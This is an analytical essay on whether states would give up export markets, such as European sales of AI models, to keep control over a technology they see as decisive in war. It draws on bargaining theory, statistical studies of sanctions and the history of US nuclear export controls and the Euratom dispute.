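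The company in the example would lose $13 billion, a fifth of its revenue. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm and a colleague wrote soon after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, puts Meta's spending on chips this year at $125 billion, so the loss is about a tenth of what one large company spends on chips. It adds that Meta is still failing to catch up with the leaders, which suggests that money does not reliably buy capability. Investors or the government could probably replace the lost revenue for a year or two, but they might be less willing to do so for a decade, especially if the European customers had gone to a competitor.

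*q* would be larger if AI development has increasing returns, meaning that a company with better models earns more and uses both the money and the models to pull further ahead. Grimm thinks this describes the industry at present but may not always do so. European money that went to a Chinese developer would then help the rival as well as harm the Americans. A European developer would be a smaller concern for now. According to Grimm, the French company Mistral reported revenue earlier in 2026 that was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

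Foreign customers also give a state influence. A country whose ministries and firms run on American models relies on American companies for updates and often for computing power. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that exporters should offer terms their allies can trust, because they may otherwise try to build their own models and stop buying. He regards a complete cut-off as an extreme step that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Withholding access over a single rule is less drastic, since the buyer could restore access by dropping it. Even so, other importers might conclude that American supply depends on American approval of their laws.

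Paying for the lead out of taxes has another drawback. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that are unsure whether others want to take territory. A state that arms to deter the others has less of its income left to enjoy, so it values peace less. This makes it more dangerous to its neighbours, who then have reason to arm too. A government that gave up export income and taxed its citizens to fund military AI would strengthen this feedback, and might make the defeat it feared more likely.

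### Which side needs the trade more

The EU's leverage rests on the assumption that a break would hurt the seller more than the buyer. The economist Albert Hirschman studied such unequal dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Every sovereign state can interrupt its own trade, which gives it influence over a partner that the interruption would hurt more. Hirschman wrote about Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe, but he did not think such influence required subsidies or even a deliberate policy. According to Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), he thought ordinary trade between large and small countries, or rich and poor ones, could produce it.

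Under this reasoning, the buyer may have more to lose than the seller. Suppose European customers pay $13 billion a year for a model that is worth $39 billion to them. Losing it without a substitute would leave them $26 billion worse off, while the company would lose $3.9 billion in profit. Closing the market would then hurt Europe far more than the company, so the company could reasonably doubt that the EU would carry out a threat to do it. But if a competitor offered the same customers a model worth $35 billion to them at the same price, they would lose only $4 billion by switching, about as much as the seller.

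The balance depends on which substitutes customers have, and that depends on who refuses to comply. If one company refuses a European rule, its customers can switch to American competitors that comply and lose little. If the US government orders all its companies to refuse, customers are left with European models, Chinese models and open models that anyone can download. Leicht says the best open models are usually a generation behind the frontier. Grimm explains that this gap might hurt firms that compete directly, as in financial trading or legal work, because a slightly better model can bring them a much larger reward. He found Anthropic's Opus 4.8 painful to use after its newer model, Fable, even on tasks where Opus had previously seemed helpful. A government order could therefore reverse the leverage even if a single company's refusal could not.

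Hirschman also described how a state can protect itself by stockpiling and by buying from reliable partners. A column on interest.co.nz compares this with today's efforts to build up semiconductor industries and stocks of rare earths. AI is harder to secure this way. Leicht points out that nobody can stockpile AI capability, because answering each new request takes computing power. He recommends that importers make it easy to switch between models, buy computing power from several countries and keep a slightly weaker developer within their alliance as a fallback. Each of these measures would reduce what Europe would lose in a break, and so restore some of its leverage.

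Grimm thinks Europe makes American restrictions less likely by becoming a major customer, because the companies would have more to lose. In the model, European adoption raises *V* and *B* but also Europe's dependence. Which effect is larger depends on whether Europe could replace its suppliers more easily than they could replace their European customers.

Wagner rejects the inference from economic dependence to political influence. A seller that knows its customer is desperate can already charge a high price. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give something up in return, for example by accepting a lower price. Both sides will agree to this only if each does better than it would by bargaining over price alone, and Wagner shows that this condition has nothing to do with which side is more dependent.

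For AI, this means comparing what a rule is worth to Europe with what it costs the United States. If a rule is worth $5 billion a year to Europe but has an expected security cost of $20 billion to the United States, no division of the gains from trade would make both prefer it. If the cost is $0.5 billion, the two sides can reach a bargain even when Europe is more dependent, though Europe may have to pay more for the rule. Wagner's model assumes that the two parties know each other's valuations, but officials who cannot agree on *p* do not know even their own. Hirschman also came to doubt that trade gave states as much influence as his book had implied, though for different reasons from Wagner's.

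The case of the Dutch company ASML suggests that dependence gives a supplier limited leverage in practice. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, so the American AI industry depends on it heavily. Yet guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that this gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could apply more pressure through security, finance and trade. He proposes a coalition that would bargain jointly with several such assets, including ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment, but concedes that Washington might pick off its members one at a time.

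Grimm is more sceptical of joint action, even within the EU. Eastern European members need American troops to deter Russia and might give in early, so including them could reduce Europe's leverage. A coalition has more assets to bargain with, but the other side can also threaten more members, and the weakest member may decide the outcome.

### When rivals forgo profitable trade

So far each government has cared only about its own gains and losses, but it may also care how much the other side gains. In international relations theory, realists argue that states often decline to cooperate because they fear others will benefit more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended this view against liberal theorists who thought international institutions could help states cooperate even without a world government.

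Suppose a state subtracts from its own gain *r* times the amount by which the other side's gain exceeds it. In the example, the United States gains at most $13 billion from selling the model and European customers gain $26 billion, a difference of $13 billion. The United States would forgo the sale only if *r* were greater than 1. It is hard to see why *r* would be that high towards an ally, though a government might well give that much weight to the gains of a country it expected to fight.

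*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argued that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face rather than their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) explains this with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopolist or in a competitive market, though it behaves differently in each case. Similarly, a state may worry more about a rival's gains when attack is easier than defence, even if its goals stay the same. On this account, *r* itself needs explaining. A belief that AI will be decisive would raise *r*, because even a small lead could then threaten a rival's survival.

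The same belief weakens a common argument for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma that Miller uses, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so players who expect to meet again can have reason to cooperate. Miller objects that the game changes completely if one player can eliminate the other, because there may be no later round. A state that expected AI to give it, or its rival, a decisive advantage would have little reason to protect trade in future decades.

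Critics disagree about how far these models extend. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for states to worry about relative gains. He was harsher about Duncan Snidal's finding that such worries matter less as the number of states grows, because he thought it rested on assumptions that avoided the realist case. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not need those assumptions.

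If Snidal is right, China's presence makes the United States less likely to give up the European market for the sake of relative gains. An American company that left Europe would deny European firms a useful product, but a Chinese company might take its customers, and the United States would then lose ground to the rival it fears most. A government that judges its position mainly against China should therefore give up sales in China long before sales in Europe, unless the European rule slowed American developers but not Chinese ones.

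## Statistical studies of economic pressure on security policy

The bargaining model shows when a state would gain by giving up a market for security, but real governments may choose differently. Economists and political scientists have studied their choices by collecting cases of economic sanctions, in which one government (the sender) cuts trade, aid or finance to change the policy of another (the target). A target that keeps its weapons programme and loses trade as a result has made roughly the choice that the United States would make if the argument about AI is right.

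*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known collection of sanctions cases. It covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or aims, so the collection contains 204 observations.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count a result of 9 or more as a success. A case can reach 9 only if both scores are at least 3, meaning the sender achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially. The Allied sanctions against Germany in the Second World War score 4 for the outcome but only 2 for their contribution, so they count as a failure.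 The scores rely heavily on the judgment of scholars who studied each case, and a change of one point can turn a failure into a success.

| Sender's goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military power | 9 | 29 | 31% |
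| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Governments under sanctions concede modest changes, such as releasing a political prisoner or paying for seized property, about half the time. They concede much less often when the sender wants them to call off a military campaign. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extends the count to 2014 and finds no success among the ten attempts since 1970 to stop a military adventure.

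The 31% for military power is harder to interpret because that group includes both world wars and the long Western embargo on technology for the Soviet Union. In those cases the senders hoped to wear down an enemy's forces and did not expect it to disarm in return for trade, so the figure does not measure how often governments accept that exchange.

Hufbauer and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a target gives in when defiance would hurt it more than compliance. This rule closely resembles the inequalities in the bargaining model. They expect pressure to fail when the target's economy is at least as large as the sender's and the target cares more about the issue. The United States would be in this position if the EU asked it to weaken something it regarded as a decisive weapon.

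In cases of "other major policy change", successful sanctions also cost the target more, averaging 5.5% of its national income compared with less than 1% in the failures. The $13 billion of European sales in the earlier example is well under 0.1% of American national income.

Other findings are more encouraging for the EU, because the United States is a democracy and an ally of most EU members. Hufbauer reports that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where the two sides had been on cordial terms, but in only 18% of cases where they had been antagonists. Sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47%) than against autocracies (27%). However, the sender's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80% of the cases, so a typical friendly target had much more reason to fear a break in relations than the United States would.

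### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only 5 of the 115 cases in the book's 1990 edition as successes, or 4.3%, according to *Chapter 3 Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of course notes. The book had counted about a third as successes.

Much of the disagreement is about cases in which the sender also used force. Hufbauer and colleagues can count a case as a success even if sanctions did not decide the outcome. In their data on attempts to weaken a target's military power, covert or military action accompanied 78% of the successes and 35% of the failures. Without such action, 2 of 15 attempts (13%) succeeded.

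Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the book's authors, debated Pape in the journal *International Security*, and he maintained his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition of the book kept the more generous standard and argues that sanctions are usually part of a larger campaign and can be necessary to its success without being sufficient. Hufbauer later added that clear victories are rare in diplomacy and that even wars often have muddled results.

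David Baldwin, a political scientist at Columbia, considered whether the two sides were asking different questions. Someone who wants to know whether sanctions are worth adding to other kinds of pressure can reasonably use the higher figure. Pape's question is more useful for a dispute over AI rules, because the EU would have no military threat to add to its economic one.

### Threats that never became sanctions

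Both counts may miss the cases where economic pressure works best. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it believes the threat, leaving the sender no reason to impose them. Sanctions therefore mostly fall on governments that have already decided they can bear them.

Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Sixty concede at once. The other 40 refuse and face sanctions, and four of them then concede. A researcher who studied only the cases where sanctions were imposed would report a success rate of 10%, although the policy had won 64 concessions.

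This effect appears faintly in the data of Hufbauer and colleagues. In 11 cases the sender made a threat but never carried it out, and nine of those succeeded, compared with 32% of the remaining 193 observations. The threats that worked include the League of Nations' 1925 warning to Greece to stop border fighting with Bulgaria. One of the two that failed was a Western threat against East Germany over the Berlin Wall.

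Eleven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a dataset of both threatened and imposed sanctions. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that researchers who used this dataset found threats of severe costs far more effective than threats of milder ones.

Drezner tested his argument on disputes over economic and regulatory goals, so it is especially relevant to the EU. If he is right, the number of companies the EU has expelled is a poor measure of the strength of its rules, because most companies comply long before that point. But his evidence does not cover security disputes. The EU may regard a rule on AI models as a matter of product safety while American officials see it as a limit on a weapon, and the target's view determines whether a threat succeeds.

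Data on threats are also incomplete, because a sender that expects a refusal may never make the threat, and the failure then goes uncounted. Hufbauer and colleagues suspect that many of the successful threats in their data were easy victories over governments already inclined to change course. If the European Commission dropped a rule because it feared American retaliation, European leverage would look stronger in the data than it was.

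### Nuclear weapons and dependence on the United States

The political scientist Nicholas Miller applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, whose military importance few governments doubt. In 1976 the United States began to make its military and economic support for other countries conditional on their forgoing nuclear weapons. Congress then passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, according to a 2014 Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*.

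In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions helped cause this decline even though they failed to stop programmes already under way. Countries that depended on the United States and expected it to punish them did not start programmes. Those that did start either depended on it very little or underestimated the risk of sanctions. The United States therefore imposed most of its sanctions on the governments least likely to respond to them.

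His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), tests this with statistics and case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan. After the sanctions policies began, states dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but the sanctions it imposed were largely ineffective. The thesis allows for one exception, in which a government that depends on the United States and has misjudged the risk may give up an existing programme once the threat becomes credible.

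Hufbauer and colleagues found a similar division. South Korea and Taiwan gave up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s under mild American pressure. India and Pakistan built bombs despite sanctions, and North Korea and Iran continued their programmes. Cutting off the supply of parts probably delayed these four countries by years, but sanctions could not make a government stop once its leaders had made nuclear weapons an overriding goal.

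Governments can yield for reasons other than dependence. Hufbauer and colleagues also count as cases of yielding Libya, which abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which failed to rebuild its arsenal. Both were hostile to the United States. But the embargo cost Iraq roughly half its annual output during the 1990s, and the United States used military force against both countries.

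These cases count against a broad version of the argument about AI. A government can believe that a weapon would transform its security and still give it up to preserve its foreign ties. South Korea and Taiwan did so while facing severe threats from their neighbours. A middle-sized country with a strong AI company might likewise accept American limits on what the company could train, if it depended on the United States for chips and defence.

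The same evidence suggests that a powerful state would refuse. The United States buys important goods from Europe but does not rely on European armies for its survival, and no European government could threaten it with a loss comparable to the one South Korea risked in the 1970s. In Miller's terms, the United States resembles the countries that went ahead with their programmes.

His findings may also overstate the effect of trade alone. Many of the dependent states received American military protection, which reduced their need for a bomb and gave them much more to lose than exports. Other barriers to proliferation, including limits on the supply of nuclear technology, could explain part of the decline. Reviewers of his later book nonetheless found his argument persuasive. In ISSF's roundtable on the book, Julia MacDonald wrote that a significant body of evidence supported his emphasis on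 American sanctions.

### What senders are willing to lose

A state that imposes sanctions also has to choose between trade and security, because it loses business. The United States kept up its restrictions on technology for the Soviet Union for nearly four decades, which shows that a government can accept such losses for a long time when it fears a military rival. However, the United States was restricting its own exports, and it had little to lose in the Soviet market compared with the European one.

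Governments have mostly imposed sanctions that cost their own economies little. Before 1985, the median sender's economy was 45 times as large as the target's. Over the last 15 years of the twentieth century, it was 453 times as large. Hufbauer and colleagues attribute the increase partly to governments becoming less willing to sanction significant countries.

The United States sometimes softened sanctions that threatened larger commercial interests. In 1998, the year of India's nuclear tests, Congress revised a law that would have blocked farm and other business contracts with India and Pakistan. The United States also waived penalties on European firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas, although it wanted to isolate Iran. These decisions are evidence against the prediction that states persist in their policies as commercial losses mount. But they concerned other countries' weapons, and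 a government might be less flexible about its own.

### From sanctions to market rules

Sanctions punish a government, which can end the pressure by changing its policy. An EU market rule binds companies and puts most of the cost on them, so a company can give way to pressure that its government would barely notice.

American sanctions on Iran offer a closer comparison. Eric Lorber, in a reply to Hufbauer, describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between American financial markets and business in Iran. This market-access leverage led many to leave Iran, although many of their home governments objected that the United States was applying its rules outside its own territory. But the United States controlled access to the dollar, and the companies gave up a much smaller market to keep a larger one. An American AI company would have to defy its own government, which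 is also the stronger party.

Market rules have another advantage over sanctions because they reward compliance at once. In a 2019 commentary, Nicholas Miller urged governments to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, because a target needs a reason to strike a bargain. A company that meets a European rule has that reason, since it can keep selling as soon as it complies.

The sanctions studies also contain few cases in which a country applied pressure mainly by restricting imports. Among senders that restricted only one side of trade, 50 chose exports and 16 chose imports. Hufbauer and colleagues give two main reasons. American presidents have had more legal freedom to stop exports, and a target can often find another buyer more easily than another source of advanced equipment.

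Cases of a weaker buyer pressing a much stronger military power are even rarer. The sender had the smaller economy in only 16 cases, and the United States has rarely been a target. The best-known exception is the Arab oil embargo of 1973, in which the senders withheld a scarce product rather than access to their markets.

China's dispute with France in the 1990s is a closer parallel to an EU limit on AI training. China froze French imports in protest at France's arms sales to Taiwan, and France stopped the sales, although its economy was then about three times the size of China's. So a smaller economy can use its market to change a military power's policy. But France gave up only sales to a third party, while an EU limit would require the United States to hold back a capability it wanted for itself.

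## Nuclear technology and the loss of export customers

Nuclear technology is probably the closest historical case of a civilian product that its home state also regards as a decisive weapon. From the 1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel abroad while trying to stop other countries from using them to make bombs, and the two aims often conflicted. Most of its policies restricted its own exports, but foreign governments sometimes set conditions too, including one on the use of the bomb.

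### The end of sharing with Britain

The United States built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help and made promises in return. Under the wartime Quebec Agreement, it could not use the bomb without the consent of both countries. Roosevelt and Churchill recorded another promise at Hyde Park in September 1944, quoted in a later State Department paper, that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after the war unless both governments ended it.

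Congress acted alone in ending nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left the two countries unable to share nuclear information. The United States lost almost no trade, because no civilian nuclear industry existed yet. Most of the burden fell on Britain, which had to develop its own bomb.

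The British veto survived a little longer. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded a 1947 meeting at which two senators raised the veto in connection with Marshall Plan aid to Europe. In January 1948 the three governments made a new informal arrangement, which, according to a State Department briefing, eliminated "embarrassing political provisions such as that in the case of the bomb". The United States thus ended a foreign constraint on its most powerful weapon, even though it had agreed to that constraint with a close ally. It sacrificed very little by doing so, because Britain needed American aid and had no large market to withhold.

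Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 1.8 megatons, on 8 November 1957, according to *Britain Goes Nuclear*. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, and in July of that year the United States and Britain signed an agreement to exchange nuclear defence information. Twelve years of American secrecy had not stopped Britain from building these weapons, and by 1958 the United States had much less left to withhold. The timing suggests that Congress loosened the control because Britain already had the technology, though the growing Soviet arsenal also gave both countries a reason to pool their work.

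### Civilian sales and American leverage

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened civilian nuclear exports. A buyer's government first had to sign a cooperation agreement with the United States and accept safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping designed to detect any diversion of material to weapons.

Fuel gave the United States more lasting influence than reactors did, because customers had to keep buying it. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope that most reactors need, so a plant has to enrich it to 2 or 3%. Weapons need more than 90%. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1975 that the United States was the only country enriching uranium for others on a large scale, using three government plants originally built for defence. GAO thought being the only large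 supplier had contributed significantly to American influence over other countries' nuclear policies, especially on weapons.

The seller held this leverage, whereas the EU held its leverage as a buyer, but both depended on how easily the other side could trade with someone else.

### The 1974 halt to new contracts

The United States began to lose its monopoly on uranium enrichment partly because its plants ran out of capacity. By June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and requests for another 91,000. It could fuel about 320,000 at most, so it stopped signing long-term contracts.

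In August the commission accepted all 15 outstanding American requests and 33 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign customers contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply them in any case. The commission then stopped taking long-term orders and expected private companies to build the next plants.

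No company had firmly committed to building an enrichment plant. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* put the cost of the leading proposal at nearly $3 billion. In the White House's *Uranium Enrichment* (1974), a set of internal memos, the budget office pressed for private ownership while Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted a review. The halt therefore came from limited capacity and a preference for private investment, so it is poor evidence that the United States gave up customers for security.

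In May 1974, just before the halt, India exploded a nuclear device. GAO later recounted that India had used material from its civilian facilities, which safeguards were supposed to prevent. Yet in June the commission exempted Egypt, Israel and Iran from its halt because Nixon had promised them fuel. The contracts depended on later cooperation agreements, but a government that put preventing the spread of weapons above all other concerns would probably not have made such promises in the Middle East at that moment.

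European countries had already begun to look for other suppliers. In the early 1970s France, West Germany, Sweden and Britain signed enrichment contracts with the Soviet Union. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were setting up Urenco, a joint enrichment company, and France was leading a similar venture, Eurodif. GAO found that European utilities had at first shown little interest in long-term American contracts because they hoped to buy from these two ventures. It warned that the American halt might further encourage such competitors, and that the United States could lose both the business and its leverage over weapons policy.

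### The 1978 Act and Euratom's refusal

After India's test, the United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export conditions. This addressed a commercial problem, since a supplier that was strict alone would lose orders to less strict ones. By 1977 the members had adopted some shared principles as national policy, according to GAO's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977).

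Congress then went further on its own with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act required customers without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under international safeguards. Customers also needed American consent to reprocess American fuel, that is, to separate out the plutonium that forms in a reactor and can be used in another reactor or a bomb. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation*, required the president to start renegotiating existing agreements "immediately".

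The largest dispute was with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose agreements gave the United States no general right to veto reprocessing. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the Act allowed exports to Euratom to continue for two years if it agreed within a month to renegotiate its agreements. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to it stopped. In July 1978 it offered only to "discuss" the agreements, and insisted on excluding reprocessing until an international study was finished. The United States accepted and resumed exports.

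The study ended in February 1980 and indicated that countries should not put off reprocessing solely because of the risk of weapons. Euratom still declined to open what it considered negotiations. But under American rules, even exploratory discussions could count as negotiations, so the State Department could say that Euratom had met the Act's condition.

To renew Euratom's exemption each year, the president then had to find that ending cooperation would seriously harm American efforts against proliferation or otherwise endanger national security. Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all did so. The last renewal message (The White House, 1995) listed talks in 21 months before formal negotiations began in 1992. Clinton argued that a cut-off would end any chance of progress with Euratom and cause serious problems in wider relations with Europe. In the bargaining model's terms, he thought giving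 up the market would itself reduce American security.

The United States and Euratom signed a new agreement on 7 November 1995, according to Nuclear Monitor's *US* (1995). In *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995), the White House told Congress that the agreement contained all the controls the 1978 Act required and would substantially strengthen American control. But the agreement, which would run for at least 30 years, also gave Euratom advance approval for reprocessing under specified conditions.

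The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) called this approval irrevocable in practice. The United States could suspend it only for a grave breach, such as a serious threat to safeguards or physical security. The Commission also obtained a clause to protect Europe from later changes in American law. The agreement gave the United States the legal right that Congress had demanded while letting Europe continue reprocessing much as before.

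By then Europe was in a stronger position. The Commission wrote that the EU no longer depended on the United States for nuclear supplies, and it expected no major damage from a short lapse. It estimated that a lapse of many years would put at risk up to 10 billion ECU (the unit of account before the euro) of European business and could cost the United States a similar amount.

In this dispute, Europe refused a foreign constraint and risked losing a supplier. It did so mainly to protect its energy plans and its reprocessing industry, although two Euratom members, France and Britain, had nuclear weapons. Governments may therefore resist foreign control of an important industry even when they do not expect that industry to win a war. If the United States refused European AI rules in the future, that alone would not show that military stakes were the reason.

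### How much business the controls cost

American reactor exports fell sharply in the 1970s, but the whole market also shrank. The table averages the annual figures in GAO's 1981 report, which measure exports by the reactors' generating capacity and exclude the communist countries' market.

| Period | All suppliers, megawatts a year | US suppliers, megawatts a year | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 6,240 | 5,360 | 86% |
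| 1974–77 | 8,600 | 3,860 | 45% |
| 1978–80 | 3,260 | 1,260 | 39% |

American exports fell by 2,600 megawatts a year between the last two periods. If American companies had kept their 45% share of the smaller market, they would have sold about 1,460 megawatts a year. Falling demand therefore accounts for about 2,400 megawatts of the drop, or more than 90%, and the lower share for about 200. Since 1970–73, exports have fallen by 4,100 megawatts a year, and the lower share accounts for nearly 40% of that drop.

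Controls cannot explain all of the lost U.S. share. It had already fallen to 60% in 1973, before India's test and the halt to enrichment contracts. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) points out that many foreign reactor makers had emerged, some with the help of technology bought from American firms. These companies first took over their home markets and then competed for exports.

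The figures for 1978–80 also cover only 12 reactors. Five were heavy-water reactors, which American companies did not make, and Americans won four of the other seven orders. But leaving out the heavy-water orders may hide an effect of the controls. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, and the Commerce Department thought Argentina had chosen one to avoid depending on enriched fuel, partly because Argentina doubted American policy. GAO concluded that it could not measure the effect of the 1978 Act.

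Individual sales give clearer evidence. Iran ordered six reactors from France and West Germany between 1975 and 1977, while resisting an American veto over reprocessing. Argentina had not accepted safeguards on all its facilities, and an American firm lost a components contract there that the industry valued at $60 million. The State Department acknowledged that the United States had to forgo some sales because buyers would not accept the safeguards.

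A letter from the Department of Energy (1979) separates the two causes particularly well. West German customers had ended two fuel contracts and were about to end two more, though all four reactors still needed fuel and would get it from a European supplier. The letter reports the reasons of only one of these customers, a utility that was satisfied with the department's service but feared that the 1978 Act would delay export licences. The department had lost four other contracts with German and Spanish customers because their reactor projects were cancelled or late. The letter is imperfect evidence, since the department sold the fuel and had an interest in blaming the licensing rules.

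Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the exports, heard similar complaints. They reported that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might turn to their own suppliers. The unpredictability seems to have mattered as much as the strictness, because a utility that planned to run a reactor for decades could adapt more easily to a strict rule than to one that Congress might change again.

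The United States never recovered its monopoly. In 1998 and early 1999 its newly privatised enrichment company won about 41% of new long-term sales, compared with 31% for Urenco and 19% for Eurodif, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American company closed its last large enrichment operation in 2013. E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry's US revival* quotes specialists who blame state-backed competition and the collapse in demand after the Fukushima accident. A later GAO report found that the American share of world nuclear exports had also fallen in the 15 years to about 2010, a period mostly after the Euratom dispute ended. Controls probably hastened the loss of customers in the 1970s, but American companies would have faced strong competitors even without them.

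### When governments chose to trade

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil at least two nuclear power plants, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany depended on American military protection and had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but it was willing to export technology that could help another country build them. GAO found that American policy had helped push Brazil towards the deal. The United States would export hardly any enrichment technology, and its shortage of enrichment capacity made Brazil doubt its fuel supply.

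In 2008 the United States led the effort to exempt India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement that customers accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India kept its nuclear weapons under the exemption. American companies hoped to sell reactors, and American officials wanted India as a partner in balancing China. Both motives favoured trade, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show that a government may lift a security control when its view of the customer changes, even though the technology remains just as dangerous.

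The United States also accepted some foreign conditions on its own nuclear industry. Canada and Australia, which both mined uranium, required trading partners to give them a say in what happened to the material. GAO reports that American officials felt they had to agree for cooperation to continue, so the new agreements gave each side rights over how the other used its exports. The 1995 agreement with Euratom also put controls on both sides.

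These conditions applied to peaceful trade and did not restrict the American weapons programme. They were closer to deployment constraints than to development constraints, and the United States accepted them for ordinary commercial and diplomatic reasons. Its acceptance is evidence against the broad claim that a state with a decisive weapon will refuse every foreign rule on the technology behind it.

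### Limits accepted from a rival

The United States did accept limits on its nuclear forces in agreements with the Soviet Union. The two countries agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Each gave up weapons or plans it valued because its rival gave up something similar.

When Britain had a veto over the American bomb, it could not offer its own restraint in exchange for American restraint, because it was an ally and was not threatening the United States with bombs. Customers for reactor fuel could not offer this exchange either. The EU cannot offer it today because it cannot promise that China will show restraint.

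### How the case fits the four predictions

The evidence moderately supports the prediction that states forgo sales. The United States gave up orders from customers that rejected its safeguards, and it stopped nuclear exports to South Africa after 1975. In 1977 President Carter also indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home and slowed work on reactors that would use plutonium. He hoped other countries would follow, but few did.

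The United States kept its conditions for countries such as India and South Africa, where it had little business to lose, but exempted Euratom, a much more important partner. It resumed exports to Euratom in 1978 and renewed the exemption for the next 15 years. By January 1981 it had also left its old agreements with 17 individual countries in place. It treated Euratom gently partly because of its size, but also because its members were allies and most had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Still, the largest exception went to the largest customers, which suggests that a government may be unwilling to lose a major market for the sake of security.

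American companies complied with the controls, but this is only weak evidence that they were willing, because they could not export reactors without a licence. They complained, and some of their concerns reached Congress. When South Korea worried about limits on its supply of enriched uranium, Congress removed them in 1980 for countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government sold the enriched uranium itself, so it had no company to overrule.

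Customers provide the best evidence that states refuse the constraints and not just the sales. Israel initialled a draft nuclear agreement with the United States in 1976. In 1979 the United States presented a version that met the requirements of the new Act, and Israel replied that it did not wish to conclude an agreement "at this time". GAO noted that Israel ran a facility outside international safeguards that observers believed could produce six kilograms of plutonium a year. GAO did not give Israel's reasons, but the choice looks very much like the one in the argument about AI, where a state declines useful trade when the condition would open its military asset to foreign control. India and South Africa also refused to put all their facilities under safeguards.

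A supplier, not a market regulator, set the conditions these countries faced, and they lost access to imports rather than export revenue. The only clear US refusal of this kind is the removal of the British veto, and no sales depended on it. The nuclear case therefore supports the idea that states protect decisive weapons from foreign control, but it includes no example of the United States giving up a large market to do so.

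### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Civilian nuclear sales were small compared with the AI business. In the 1974 financial year the United States earned $381 million from enriching uranium for foreign customers, of which $270 million came from a special advance sale to Japan. Prices have since risen more than sixfold, so the total would be about $2.5 billion today, or about a fifth of the European sales assumed for a single AI company in the bargaining example. Reactors brought in more, but orders were rare. One sale of two reactors to South Korea in 1979 involved about $1.4 billion of exports.

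Export revenue also mattered less to the weapons programme. The government had paid for its enrichment plants to meet defence needs and later used them to supply power stations. Losing a foreign utility as a customer did not weaken the American arsenal, whereas losing AI customers could reduce the funds for the next model. American restraint in nuclear exports was cheap by comparison, so it is weak evidence of what the government would do if restraint were expensive.

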